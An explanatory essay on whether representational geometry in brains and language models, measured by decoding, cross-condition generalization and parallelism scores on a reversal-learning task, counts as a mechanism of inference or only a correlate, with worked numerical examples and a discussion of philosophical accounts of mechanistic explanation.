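# Representational geometry as an explanation of reasoning in neural networks: what counts as evidence

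## The claim and the task it rests on

Representational geometry is the arrangement of the activity patterns that a neural network, or a population of neurons in a brain, produces under different conditions. It covers how far apart the patterns lie, what angles they form and how many dimensions they fill. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers measure it with much the same mathematics, partly because the arrangement limits what later stages of processing can read out, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out.

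Some researchers want representational geometry to do more than describe networks. A review of the field, *Neural population geometry* (2021), calls geometry "a useful population-level mechanistic descriptor" of how a system carries out a task. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) goes further and calls one arrangement "a mechanistic principle" of inference in these models. In that arrangement, a network codes each variable of a problem along its own direction, which stays the same whatever values the other variables take. The rival view is that the arrangement accompanies inference but does not contribute to it.

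### Activity as points in a space

An activation vector lists the activity of each neuron in a population at a given moment, for instance how many times each one fired during the last 900 milliseconds. Treating each number as a coordinate makes the vector a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, built such points from recordings of 1,378 neurons in two monkeys.

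Artificial networks produce activation vectors too, and an experimenter can read off every number exactly. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as two additions:

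- An attention block takes a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions in the text and adds it to the current vector: *x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x* and earlier positions).
- A feed-forward block works on the current position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result: *x*″ = *x*′ + FeedForward(*x*′).

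The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so each token produces a series of points in a 4,096-dimensional space as it passes through the layers. Because each block adds to the stream, information that an early layer writes along one direction can still be readable many layers later.

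The vector from a single trial is noisy, so researchers group trials by condition. A condition is one combination of the task's variables, such as context 1, left response and high reward. The average of the vectors in a condition is its centroid. Most of what follows concerns a few centroids and the straight lines between them.

Researchers usually test whether a variable is present in the activity by training a linear decoder, or probe. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses a common variant that converts the weighted sum into a probability. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the threshold sets the position of a flat boundary at right angles to it.

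A decoder can succeed on two quite different arrangements. Take two stimuli, A and B, each in two contexts, and give the four centroids three coordinates:

| Condition | Reusable code | Separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| A, context 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| A, context 2 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| B, context 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| B, context 2 | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 2) |

A linear decoder trained on all four conditions can read context from either column. If it is trained on A alone, it learns to check whether the second coordinate exceeds 1. This rule also works for B in the reusable code. In the other code it assigns both B conditions to context 1, so the decoder is right half the time, which is chance level. The two codes differ in their coding directions, the vectors from context 1 to context 2. In the reusable code this vector is (0, 2, 0) for both A and B, while in the other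 code it lies along the second axis for A and the third for B. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract when a decoder can transfer in this way. The two standard scores for abstraction are cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score.

A subspace is a flat piece of activation space, such as a line or plane through the origin. A manifold may curve, and in strict use it is a surface with a definite shape. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of work on neural populations, distinguishes subspaces that an analyst defines by some procedure from manifolds whose geometry or topology is reproducible. Many papers do not make this distinction. Zeng and Wang, for example, write of "orthogonal, disentangled manifolds", but they measure eight groups of points and the directions between them, so "subspace" or "direction" would be the safer word.

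"Orthogonal" means at right angles, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are orthogonal. For two random directions in *d* dimensions, its typical size is about 1/√*d*. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, which puts the angle within about one degree of 90. Bernardi and colleagues observe that the same is true of neurons. If every condition evoked a random pattern, the patterns would be nearly orthogonal given enough neurons. A right angle between a context direction and a stimulus direction is therefore weak evidence that anything has organized them. Parallel context directions for A and B are stronger evidence, because they would not line up by chance.

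### The reversal-learning task

Both camps argue over a contextual reversal-learning task. Bernardi and colleagues gave it to monkeys, with four fractal images and a button to hold or release. Zeng and Wang turned it into text, replacing the images with four pseudowords, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru". New ones are drawn for each session so that their meaning can't help. On each trial, one word appears and the subject answers left or right. A correct answer earns 25 dollars or 5 dollars, according to a fixed scheme, and a wrong one earns nothing.

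The correct answer depends on which of two hidden contexts is in effect. If "baf" calls for left in context 1, it calls for right in context 2, and the other three words reverse in the same way. Each context lasts for a block of 15 to 32 trials, then switches without warning. A session has at most 320 trials, in 10 to 16 blocks. The word alone doesn't reveal the context, so the subject has to infer it from recent trials.

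Consider two learners who have both mastered context 1, in which (to pick one possible assignment) "baf" and "teq" go left while "zir" and "dru" go right. The first stores four separate associations and changes one only when that word produces an error. The second keeps track of which context is in force. The context now switches:

| Trial after the switch | Word | Correct answer now | Separate associations | Inferred context |
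|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baf | right | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| 2 | teq | right | left (wrong) | right (correct) |
| 3 | baf | right | right (correct) | right (correct) |
| 4 | zir | left | right (wrong) | left (correct) |
| 5 | dru | left | right (wrong) | left (correct) |

Both learners fail on trial 1, because neither has any evidence of the switch yet, and both succeed on trial 3, because "baf" has already been corrected. Their results differ only on trials 2, 4 and 5, where each word appears for the first time since the rule changed. Someone who relearns word by word makes four errors, while someone who infers the context makes one. The idealized associative learner scores zero on those three trials, rather than 50 percent, because its old answers are now systematically wrong.

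The monkeys behaved like the second learner. Their accuracy fell below chance on the first image after a switch and rose above chance on the first showings of the other three images. One animal can also use both strategies. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* reports that macaques in two kinds of reversal task track switches between hidden states as well as the values of particular choices.

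Zeng and Wang classify each session by the subject's answers to the first new word after the error trial in each block. They pool these answers over the session and run a binomial test against guessing. A session counts as inference-present if the answers are above chance and the subject had also learned the rule well enough to answer reliably just before each switch. A session with nine switches needs at least eight correct answers to reach the 5 percent level, and one with fifteen needs at least twelve. Because this threshold is fairly high, the "inference-absent" label covers subjects who infer the switch only some of the time, as well as those who guess or persist with the old rule.

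The task limits what "inference" can mean here. A word is new only relative to the current block. By the third or fourth block, a subject has usually encountered every word under both rules and has to recognize which of two familiar rule sets applies again. Bernardi and colleagues make the same point about their monkeys, which had experienced all the conditions repeatedly. They assume that conditions new only to the decoder are a reasonable stand-in for real novelty.

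The text version also gives feedback differently. According to Zeng and Wang's Methods, the running prompt records the correct response and its reward for every past trial, even when the model chose wrongly. A person learns of the switch by receiving a reward of zero, whereas the model sees a line that pairs "baf" with right below earlier lines that pair it with left. The model therefore isn't quite learning from its own mistake. The new line is still a single piece of evidence, though, and applying it to "teq" still requires an inference beyond "baf".

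### The claim and the three questions inside it

The geometric claim about this task is that the centroid for a stimulus in a context is the sum of three vectors: a common mean, a vector that depends only on the context, and a vector that depends only on the stimulus. If the activity fits that sum, moving from context 1 to context 2 shifts the centroids of all four stimuli by the same amount in the same direction, as in the reusable code above.

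This might help because an error on "baf" moves the network's state along the context direction. Since "teq" shares that direction, any later stage that reads context on "teq" trials picks up the change at once, and the network doesn't have to learn about "teq" separately. Zeng and Wang make a similar argument, and they report that context directions are more parallel in sessions where language models infer than in sessions where they don't. Their benchmark is *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024), which reports a comparable arrangement in the hippocampus of neurosurgical patients after they had learned to infer. The paper says only that the relation "suggests" such geometries are important for complex cognition.

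The arrangement that makes context easy to transfer also prevents a linear decoder from reading out the correct response in this task. Suppose A calls for left in context 1 and right in context 2, and B the reverse. In the reusable code, the four centroids form a rectangle with the two "left" conditions at opposite corners. This is an exclusive-or pattern, and no straight line separates the "left" conditions from the "right" ones, so some nonlinear step has to combine context and stimulus. With the separate codes in the other column, the four points do not lie in one plane, so a flat boundary can split them in any way. Bernardi and colleagues expect context and stimulus to be mixed nonlinearly when the monkey decides. They also show that a moderately distorted rectangle can keep most of the transfer and still allow every split. Even on a charitable reading, then, a perfectly clean geometry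 could be only part of how the inference is made.

To call the geometry a "mechanism" is to answer three questions at once, and they need different evidence.

Recordings of activity can establish whether the arrangement is present, without any intervention on the system. One computes centroids, checks whether the coding directions are parallel and tests whether decoders transfer. The arrangement can be present even if nothing downstream in the network uses the context direction.

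*Does the system use it?* A transformer may not use what its middle layers encode about context, because the session's history is in the prompt and an attention head in a late layer can get information directly from the latest lines. Showing use requires changing the activity along the context direction, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the answers reverse for all four words.

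*Does it explain the inference?* A network might read its context direction on every trial even though an earlier step makes the inference, by comparing the latest feedback with the history and registering that the rule has changed. The direction would then only store the result. The explanation could also lie in the information rather than its format, since both columns of the small table of coordinates contain the context in full. To say that the arrangement explains the inference, one has to show that the system would infer worse, or not at all, if the same information were arranged less conveniently. Behaviour can't establish this. Bernardi and colleagues grant that a subject could pass their test with a large look-up table of possible trial sequences and no explicit knowledge of context.

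## How the geometry of activations is measured

Whether a network has a reusable context direction depends on how its activations are arranged, and no single number describes that arrangement. Most papers report decoding accuracy, cross-condition generalization performance and the parallelism score together, often with an estimate of dimension. These measures can support different conclusions about the same data.

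### Decoding and transfer

A linear decoder with weights *w* and offset *k* classifies an activation vector *x* by the sign of *w*·*x* + *k*, and decoding accuracy is the share of trials it classifies correctly. Accuracy is measured only on trials left out of the fitting, because in a space with more dimensions than trials, a flat boundary can reproduce nearly any labelling of its training data. Zeng and Wang use five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the trials into five parts, fit the decoder to four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. Their decoder is a linear support vector machine, whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the classes.

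Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) leaves out whole conditions instead of scattered trials. The reversal-learning task has eight conditions, one for each combination of context, response and reward, and four of them belong to each context. The procedure for context is then:

1. Set aside one condition from each context.
2. Fit the decoder to the remaining three against three.
3. Measure its accuracy on the two conditions set aside.
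4. Repeat for all 4 × 4 = 16 choices and average.

A code with no organization has an average CCGP of 50 percent, but scores can be lower. Each stimulus has one correct response and one reward in a given context, so the eight conditions are also four stimuli under two contexts. In 12 of the 16 splits, the two conditions held out for testing involve different stimuli, say "baf" in context 1 and "teq" in context 2. The training data then contain "baf" only in context 2 and "teq" only in context 1. If the network represented only the stimulus, the decoder would get both test conditions wrong. In the other four splits it would have to guess, so the average across all 16 would be 12.5 percent. A CCGP well below 50 percent can therefore reflect a strong stimulus code, which may be why Zeng and Wang find a context CCGP of 0.29 in the lower layers of their base models.

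Their second version of the test avoids the problem by fitting the context decoder to one pair of stimuli, each in both contexts, and testing it on another pair. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* uses a similar design, fitting a decoder to one stimulus set and testing it on a second, then swapping the sets.

Transfer scores can also fall below one half when the code reverses direction. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained to tell left from right using activity related to a person's own position on a screen. The decoder scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person was chasing, but 0.32 for the prey the person had not chosen. The paper interprets the lower score as the same axis with its direction inverted.

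### The parallelism score

The parallelism score (PS) skips the decoder and compares coding directions. Match each of the four conditions on one side of a division with a condition on the other side, and subtract the centroids in each match. This gives four vectors, *v*₁ to *v*₄, which form six pairs. Their mean cosine is

(1/6) Σ (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*) / (|*vᵢ*| |*vⱼ*|), summed over the six pairs *i* < *j*.

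There are 4! = 24 ways to match four conditions with four others, and the parallelism score (PS) is the largest of the 24 means. Bernardi and colleagues, who introduced the score, note that a high PS usually predicts high cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), but there are important exceptions, even with only four points.

### A worked example

Let context be *c* = +1 or −1 and stimulus *s* = +1 or −1, and put the four centroids at

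*x*(*c*, *s*) = *c*·*a* + *s*·*b* + *g*·*c*·*s*·*e*,

where *a*, *b* and *e* are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The first term carries context and the second carries the stimulus. The third depends on the combination, and *g* sets its strength. Projecting any centroid onto *a* returns *c*, so a decoder fitted to all four conditions can read context whatever the value of *g*.

At *s* = +1 the context direction is *x*(+1, +1) − *x*(−1, +1) = 2*a* + 2*g*·*e*. At *s* = −1 it is 2*a* − 2*g*·*e*. Their dot product is 4 − 4*g*², and each has squared length 4 + 4*g*², so the cosine between them is (1 − *g*²)/(1 + *g*²).

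We now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The table compares a decoder fitted to all four conditions with one fitted at *s* = +1 and tested at *s* = −1. The last column gives a measure of dimension, which we explain below.

| *g* | Cosine between context directions | Accuracy, all conditions | Accuracy on the unseen stimulus | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
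| 0 | 1 | 98% | 98% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 98% | 91% | 2.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 98% | 50% | 3 |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 98% | 8% | 2.56 |

Ordinary decoding accuracy stays the same while transfer accuracy falls to chance and then below it. At *g* = 1 the four centroids are equally far apart, forming a regular tetrahedron. Random activity patterns over many neurons form the same shape, so a network with no organization would also belong in this row. Transfer can still work when the coding directions are substantially misaligned. In the second row, their cosine is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, and the decoder still gets nine trials in ten right.

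If *g* = 0, the noise is removed and *b* is tilted to 45 degrees from *a*, both context directions are still exactly 2*a*, so PS stays at 1. A decoder fitted at *s* = +1 measures position along *a* and puts its threshold at the midpoint of its two training points. That midpoint is *b*, whose position along *a* is cos 45° = 0.71. At *s* = −1 the two centroids lie at 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 and −1 − 0.71 = −1.71. Both fall below the threshold, so the decoder assigns both to context −1 and misclassifies half the points, even though its direction is correct.

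With unit lengths, this failure occurs at angles below 60 degrees. If the stimulus code is ten times as strong as the context code, it occurs below 87 degrees, so even a nearly right angle can be too small. A decoder fitted on both stimuli can compensate by weighting only the part of *a* at right angles to *b*. The full procedure, with three conditions against three, allows this correction, so its CCGP can stay high where the single-stimulus test fails.

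Parallel, orthogonal and low-dimensional are therefore three different properties. The tilted arrangement is parallel but not orthogonal. Its participation ratio is 1.33, lower than the untilted square's, although it transfers worse. At *g* = 1, the average context direction is orthogonal to the average stimulus direction, but the separate context directions aren't parallel. If the centroids are *s*·*b* + *c*·*s*·*e*, they lie in a plane, but the two context directions are opposite. A paper that reports low-dimensional, orthogonal structure has therefore not yet shown that context is reusable.

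The same example shows a weakness in taking the best pairing. With *g* = 1 and the stimulus code halved, the centroids are *c*·*a* + 0.5*s*·*b* + *c*·*s*·*e*. Matching each stimulus with itself across contexts gives a cosine of 0. Matching each stimulus with the other one gives directions 2*a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*, whose cosine is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, and PS reports the larger value. In the reversal task, the product *c*·*s* is the correct response, so the pairing with the higher cosine matches conditions that share a response. The 0.6 would mean that context is coded consistently across responses, but inference in this task needs consistency across stimuli. Papers that report PS for context should state which pairing produced the score.

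### Shattering dimensionality

Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, called balanced dichotomies. There are 70 ways to choose four conditions out of eight, but that counts each division twice. A few of the dichotomies have names, such as context, response and reward, but most correspond to no variable that an experimenter would think of.

Bernardi and colleagues define shattering dimensionality as a linear decoder's average accuracy over all 35 dichotomies, the ways of splitting eight conditions into two groups of four. It runs from about 0.5 to 1 and measures how many different responses a simple readout could produce from the same activity. High values are interpreted as flexibility, which trades off against abstraction. If the eight condition centroids sit at the corners of a perfect box, with context, response and reward along its edges, a linear decoder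 can perfectly separate only 7 of the 35 dichotomies. These are the three variables themselves and four "majority votes" among them.

The trade-off between decoding many dichotomies and generalizing across conditions isn't strict. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. Every dichotomy could be decoded from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only parity and magnitude, the two variables the network was trained to report, had a higher cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) than randomly placed points would give. Checking all 35 dichotomies helps researchers avoid reading much into a score for a variable such as context when an arbitrary grouping of conditions would score as high.

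### Dimension and the angles between subspaces

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of what remains, and so on. The variances along these directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The participation ratio condenses them into one effective dimension:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

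If variance is equal along *n* directions and zero elsewhere, PR is *n*. In the worked example the variances are 1, 1 and *g*², so PR = (2 + *g*²)²/(2 + *g*⁴). Small variances barely affect PR. At *g* = 0.1 it is 2.02, close to the value of 2 for a plane, but a decoder can still read the combination *c*·*s* along *e* if the noise in that direction is small enough. Bernardi and colleagues found this in their recordings, where PCA gave a low dimension while shattering dimensionality was high, most clearly before the stimulus appeared.

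Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a curve or surface. One way to estimate it is to count a point's neighbours within a given radius and see how the count grows with the radius. Doubling the radius roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* describes a ring that lies in a plane, with an effective dimension of 2, on which a decoder transfers from the left half to the right. When the ring bends out of the plane, its effective dimension rises and transfer gets worse, but its intrinsic dimension stays 1 because one angle still locates every point. Activity can therefore be "low-dimensional" in the intrinsic sense whether or not a linear decoder transfers well.

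Variables with more than two values may need a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction. Principal angles compare two such subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already used in the same subspace. If the columns of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of *Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

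Small principal angles show that two sets of activity occupy the same part of the space, but not that they encode information in the same way. If two codes run in opposite directions along the same line, the principal angle between them is zero, but a shared decoder gives wrong answers. The hippocampal study with the inverted prey code similarly illustrates that a decoder for one subspace may not work in another, even when a linear transformation maps the first onto the second.

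*The geometry of cognition* points out that PCA makes its components orthogonal by construction, so a right angle between two components of one analysis is not a finding. Orthogonality between separately fitted subspaces can be informative, especially if it replicates in independent data.

### When a subspace counts as a manifold

Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022), in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, give the mathematical definition of a manifold, a space that locally resembles ordinary Euclidean space. They add that recorded activity supplies only a cloud of points, which researchers take as samples from such a space. *The geometry of cognition* sets three criteria that a subspace must meet before it counts as a manifold:

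- The geometry recurs across sessions, animals or separate parts of the data.
- It has curvature or topology that a linear projection misses, such as a closed ring.
- It constrains the activity, either by limiting the paths that the circuit can follow or by fixing how values of a variable map onto states.

The review's examples come from working memory. Activity for a remembered vibration frequency lies roughly along a line, while activity for a remembered location forms a ring, matching the circular layout of the possible locations. The ring is the better candidate because a flat subspace doesn't describe how it closes on itself.

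Eight centroids from three two-valued variables can't meet the second criterion. The design has no values between context 1 and context 2, so the data contain no local neighbourhoods in which to look for curvature. The centroids can show parallel directions and flat subspaces, which are enough for the claim about inference. Testing whether a network represents context on a curved surface would require a context that varies by degrees.

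### What chance would produce

By the 1/√*d* rule, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. The largest cosine between a direction in one random subspace and a direction in another is about 0.1 if both subspaces of this space are 10-dimensional, and about 0.3 if both are 100-dimensional.

Activity rarely fills its space evenly, so the nominal number of dimensions can be misleading. If most of the variance lies in 25 dimensions, two random directions drawn from that variance typically have a cosine near 0.2 in magnitude. Researchers therefore have to calculate the chance benchmark in the same space as the measurement. Zeng and Wang usually use PCA to reduce each session to the components that hold 95 percent of the variance, which leaves far fewer dimensions than the raw activations.

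Decoding and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) need different null data. For decoding, researchers shuffle the class labels and repeat the cross-validation. This keeps every activation vector and breaks only the link between vectors and labels, so scoring above the shuffled data shows that the activity contains information about the variable. Shuffling is a poor benchmark for CCGP. With little noise, all the trials of a held-out condition fall on the same side of the boundary, and one split scores 0, 50 or 100 percent. Random arrangements of a few conditions therefore give a much wider spread of scores than shuffled trials do. The hippocampal prey study compared its values of 0.73 and 0.32 with results from shuffled labels. That test rules out a lack of information but doesn't show how often a randomly oriented axis would do as well.

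For CCGP and PS, Zeng and Wang instead permute the order of the dimensions, using a different permutation for each condition. This preserves the length of every vector and the distances between trials of the same condition, but removes any resemblance between conditions. Any such resemblance can raise a score above this null, so exceeding it is only modest evidence. Bernardi and colleagues also use a null with the opposite starting point, an idealized geometry. They placed eight clouds of points at the corners of a perfect box, tuned its sides to reproduce the measured CCGP, and computed shattering dimensionality 100 times for each brain area. The recorded values were higher than in every run, which rules out a perfect box as a description of the geometry in those areas.

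Choosing the best of 24 pairings raises the parallelism score (PS) even for random points, because the maximum of several noisy values exceeds their average. The increase is about 0.004 when the points are spread evenly across 4,096 dimensions and about 0.06 when they are spread evenly across 20. Zeng and Wang choose the best pairing in their permuted data too, so their significance tests account for this increase. A raw PS still isn't comparable with a cosine for one fixed pairing.

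Resampling trials can also bias decoding accuracy, before any null model is applied. Zeng and Wang draw 15 correct trials per condition, with replacement where a condition has fewer. They cross-validate afterwards, so copies of one trial can land in both the training and test sets. If a condition has ten distinct trials and 12 of the 15 draws are used for training, the chance that a test trial has an exact copy in the training set is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent. This can inflate decoding accuracy, mostly in sessions with many errors, because those have the fewest correct trials. It would tend to narrow the gap between inference-present and inference-absent sessions, since the latter contain more errors. CCGP is unaffected because the test conditions contribute nothing to the training set. Bernardi and colleagues avoid the leak by setting aside five test trials per condition before they resample.

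### Simpler sources of structure

Eight centroids span at most seven dimensions once their mean is subtracted, regardless of the number of neurons. A dimension of three or four is low compared with seven, which is the relevant maximum even when there are 4,096 neurons.

Smoothness over time has a similar effect. A random walk in a space with very many dimensions, where each step goes in a fresh random direction, has no preferred directions. But PCA on a long walk gives components whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first component captures about 61 percent of the total variance and the participation ratio is 2.5. The first component traces half a cosine wave over time and the second a full one. Plotted against each other, they form a clean arc that a reader could easily mistake for a curved manifold. This risk is greatest in studies that follow activations from token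 to token through a text.

Li's commentary *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* lists three features that can account for apparent population structure: the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time and the correlation of signals across neurons. It discusses a proposed remedy, which is to generate artificial data that keep these features but are otherwise random, and to credit the population only with structure beyond what these features produce. Analysts' choices are another source of error. Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that dimension reduction is a convenient way to describe neural data, from a strong one, that it shows how circuits actually compute. He demonstrates that seemingly harmless choices of method can make either appear true.

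Slow drift in activations is a particular problem for the reversal task, because context comes in blocks. If a model's activations drift as the prompt grows longer, all the trials in one block could share a pattern unrelated to the rule, and a decoder with enough dimensions could learn which patterns belong to context 1. Holding out a condition doesn't prevent this, since its trials come from the same blocks as the training trials and share their patterns. CCGP could then be high without any general code for context. Neither of Zeng and Wang's null models preserves the block structure, so neither can detect the effect. Drift is less of a problem for Bernardi and colleagues' analysis, which draws each neuron's trials independently and so scrambles any pattern specific to one block. Drift alone would probably raise scores in inference-present and inference-absent sessions alike, so it would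 distort the absolute values more than the difference between the groups. Fitting the decoder on some blocks and testing it on others would show whether drift accounts for a high score.

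## What separates a mechanism from a correlate

If a context decoder fitted on some blocks also works on the others, and its score beats every sensible null, the network has a reusable context direction. That direction could still predict the context without affecting what the network does, just as a barometer reading predicts storms without affecting them. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what makes a predictor an explanation, and people who study language models have begun to borrow from their work.

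### Causes and parts

Under interventionism, the account of causation most closely associated with the philosopher James Woodward, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. The intervention must set *X* independently of its usual causes, and any effect it has on *Y* must come through *X*. Pushing the barometer's needle by hand meets both conditions but doesn't change the weather, so the needle's position doesn't count as a cause of the weather. The account places few limits on what *X* can be, so *X* can be a position along a direction in activation space just as it can be the firing of a neuron.

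A mechanism is more than a single cause. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) gave the standard definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce some change. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers studying the inner workings of language models seek explanations of this kind. They add that a key virtue of these explanations is that anyone who knows the parts knows where to intervene. In the reversal task, the parts would include one that registers the error on "baf", one that holds the inferred context, and one that combines that context with the next word.

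Under Craver's mutual manipulability test, a part belongs to a mechanism only if changing the part changes the behaviour and starting the behaviour changes the part. An experimenter who switches the rule and sees activity move along the context direction has shown only the second effect. Showing the first requires intervening on the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Kaplan and Craver (2011) similarly argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model of a neural system explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Otherwise it merely redescribes the phenomenon. The geometric claim is also a mathematical model, a sum of three vectors. It may fit the centroids very well, but the mapping is missing until someone can identify which component of the network sets the context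 term and which responds to it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn demands like these into a definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces causes and makes predictions that could fail. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains that the causal condition requires a continuous, step-by-step chain rather than a statistical correlation. The geometric claim does well on the first and last conditions, because it concerns the network's own activations and could turn out false. Its entities are more doubtful, because a centroid is an average over trials and the network may never produce that exact vector. A parallelism score doesn't meet the causal condition, because it contains no steps.

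### Explaining with state spaces

Some neuroscientists think this is the wrong standard for an explanation. On what they call the Hopfieldian view, after the physicist John Hopfield, a population's activity space and the movements within it explain cognition. The wiring between neurons explains only how the population comes to have that space. One argument for the view is that the trajectories look much the same whichever neurons the experimenter samples.

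Some philosophers have defended explanations that don't work by mapping parts. Ross (2014) argues in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that the mechanist scheme can't accommodate a particular mathematical model. She treats it as a minimal model, which explains the shared behaviour of physically different systems by showing that their differences don't matter. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, likewise defends computational explanation as distinct. This approach would suit Zeng and Wang, because a hippocampus and a transformer have hardly any parts in common. But they would have to show that the differing details are irrelevant, and similar scores in two systems are far from enough to show that.

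The dispute may be narrower for language models than it sounds. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Mechanisms nest, so a neuron's firing is a component at one level and the product of ion channels opening and closing at the level below. Researchers can pick the level that best supports prediction and intervention, and a direction in activation space can then be a part. *The geometry of cognition* makes the compatible point that signals in brains can be separable across a population even when single neurons respond to mixtures of them. A context direction therefore doesn't require a class of "context neurons". The review treats attractor-like dynamics as candidate mechanisms, but describes subspaces only as dimensions for a linear readout.

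Under the strong principle in Humphries (2020), *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, neurons are a noisy way of carrying a few latent signals. A count of dimensions can't establish this. Humphries discusses a recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, in which 128 components captured some 86 percent of the variance. This count could be seen as high, or as low because it is only about 1 percent of the possible dimensions. The recording also had a time step of 500 milliseconds, and longer steps tend to lower the count.

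Humphries suggests that the time step should ideally match the timescale of whatever reads out the population, which researchers rarely know. He also looks beyond dimension reduction for evidence that the nervous system uses the low-dimensional signal. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a low-dimensional signal from the crawling circuit is enough to decode the commands going to the neck muscles, and adding dimensions doesn't help. This is suggestive, but the analyst supplied the decoder, so the result doesn't show that the slug itself reads the signal this way. As a point against the strong principle, Humphries notes that mouse cortex has 117 known classes of neuron, a diversity that the principle doesn't obviously require.

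Fehrman and Meliza (2024), in *Model Predictive Control of the Neural Manifold*, express a similar contrast in two equations, where *x* is the activity of the neurons and *z* is a smaller set of latent variables. In the descriptive reading, the analyst computes *z* from the activity (*z* = *Gx*). In the generative reading, the activity is a function of *z* plus noise (*x* = *Fz* + noise). Both can fit the same recording. They propose testing for causal effects by controlling *z*, and in a simulated spiking network they steered it along chosen paths by selecting the images the network received. However, their controller works even when its model of the latent dynamics differs from the process that generates the activity, so steering a latent variable does not prove that the circuit computes with it.

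### What acts on a single trial

There is a more basic difficulty with calling geometry a cause, whichever account of explanation one prefers:

1. Parallelism, transfer and dimension belong to sets of activation vectors. Zeng and Wang compute them from many trials, grouped into eight conditions.
2. On a single trial, the network produces one activation vector at each layer and text position, and the trial belongs to one condition.
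3. Whatever produces the answer on a trial must be present on that trial.
4. So the geometry doesn't produce the answer on any trial.

Suppose a network answers "right" to "teq" in context 2. Different weights could leave all its activity on "teq" trials unchanged but change the direction of its activity for "zir" and "dru". The parallelism score would fall, but the network would still answer "right" to "teq".

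Transformers complicate the second premise a little. The prompt holds the whole session, so an attention head can compare the current vector with any vector from an earlier trial. Relations between vectors can therefore affect the computation within one forward pass. But a head compares particular vectors, and no component averages cosines over conditions, so the argument still holds for the scores that papers report.

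The best reply separates two things to explain. What acts on a trial is the vector's coordinate along the context direction. The geometry explains why one later stage, with fixed weights, can use that coordinate whichever word comes up. Let the later stage respond to *w*·*x*, and let a switch of context shift the activity for word *i* by the vector *vᵢ*. The stage's reading changes by

*w*·*vᵢ* = |*w*| |*vᵢ*| cos *θᵢ*,

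where *θᵢ* is the angle between *w* and *vᵢ*. If all four shifts are the same vector, the reading changes equally for every word. If the shift for "teq" is as long as the others but lies 60 degrees from *w*, the stage gets only half the signal it would get from a shift along *w*. At 90 degrees it gets nothing, and beyond that its reading moves the wrong way.

Suppose that on the reversal task, the error on "baf" has left the context coordinate at −1, and the model answers "right" to "teq". If the coordinate had been +1 and everything else the same, the model would have answered "left". This is an ordinary causal claim about one vector, and interventionism can account for it.

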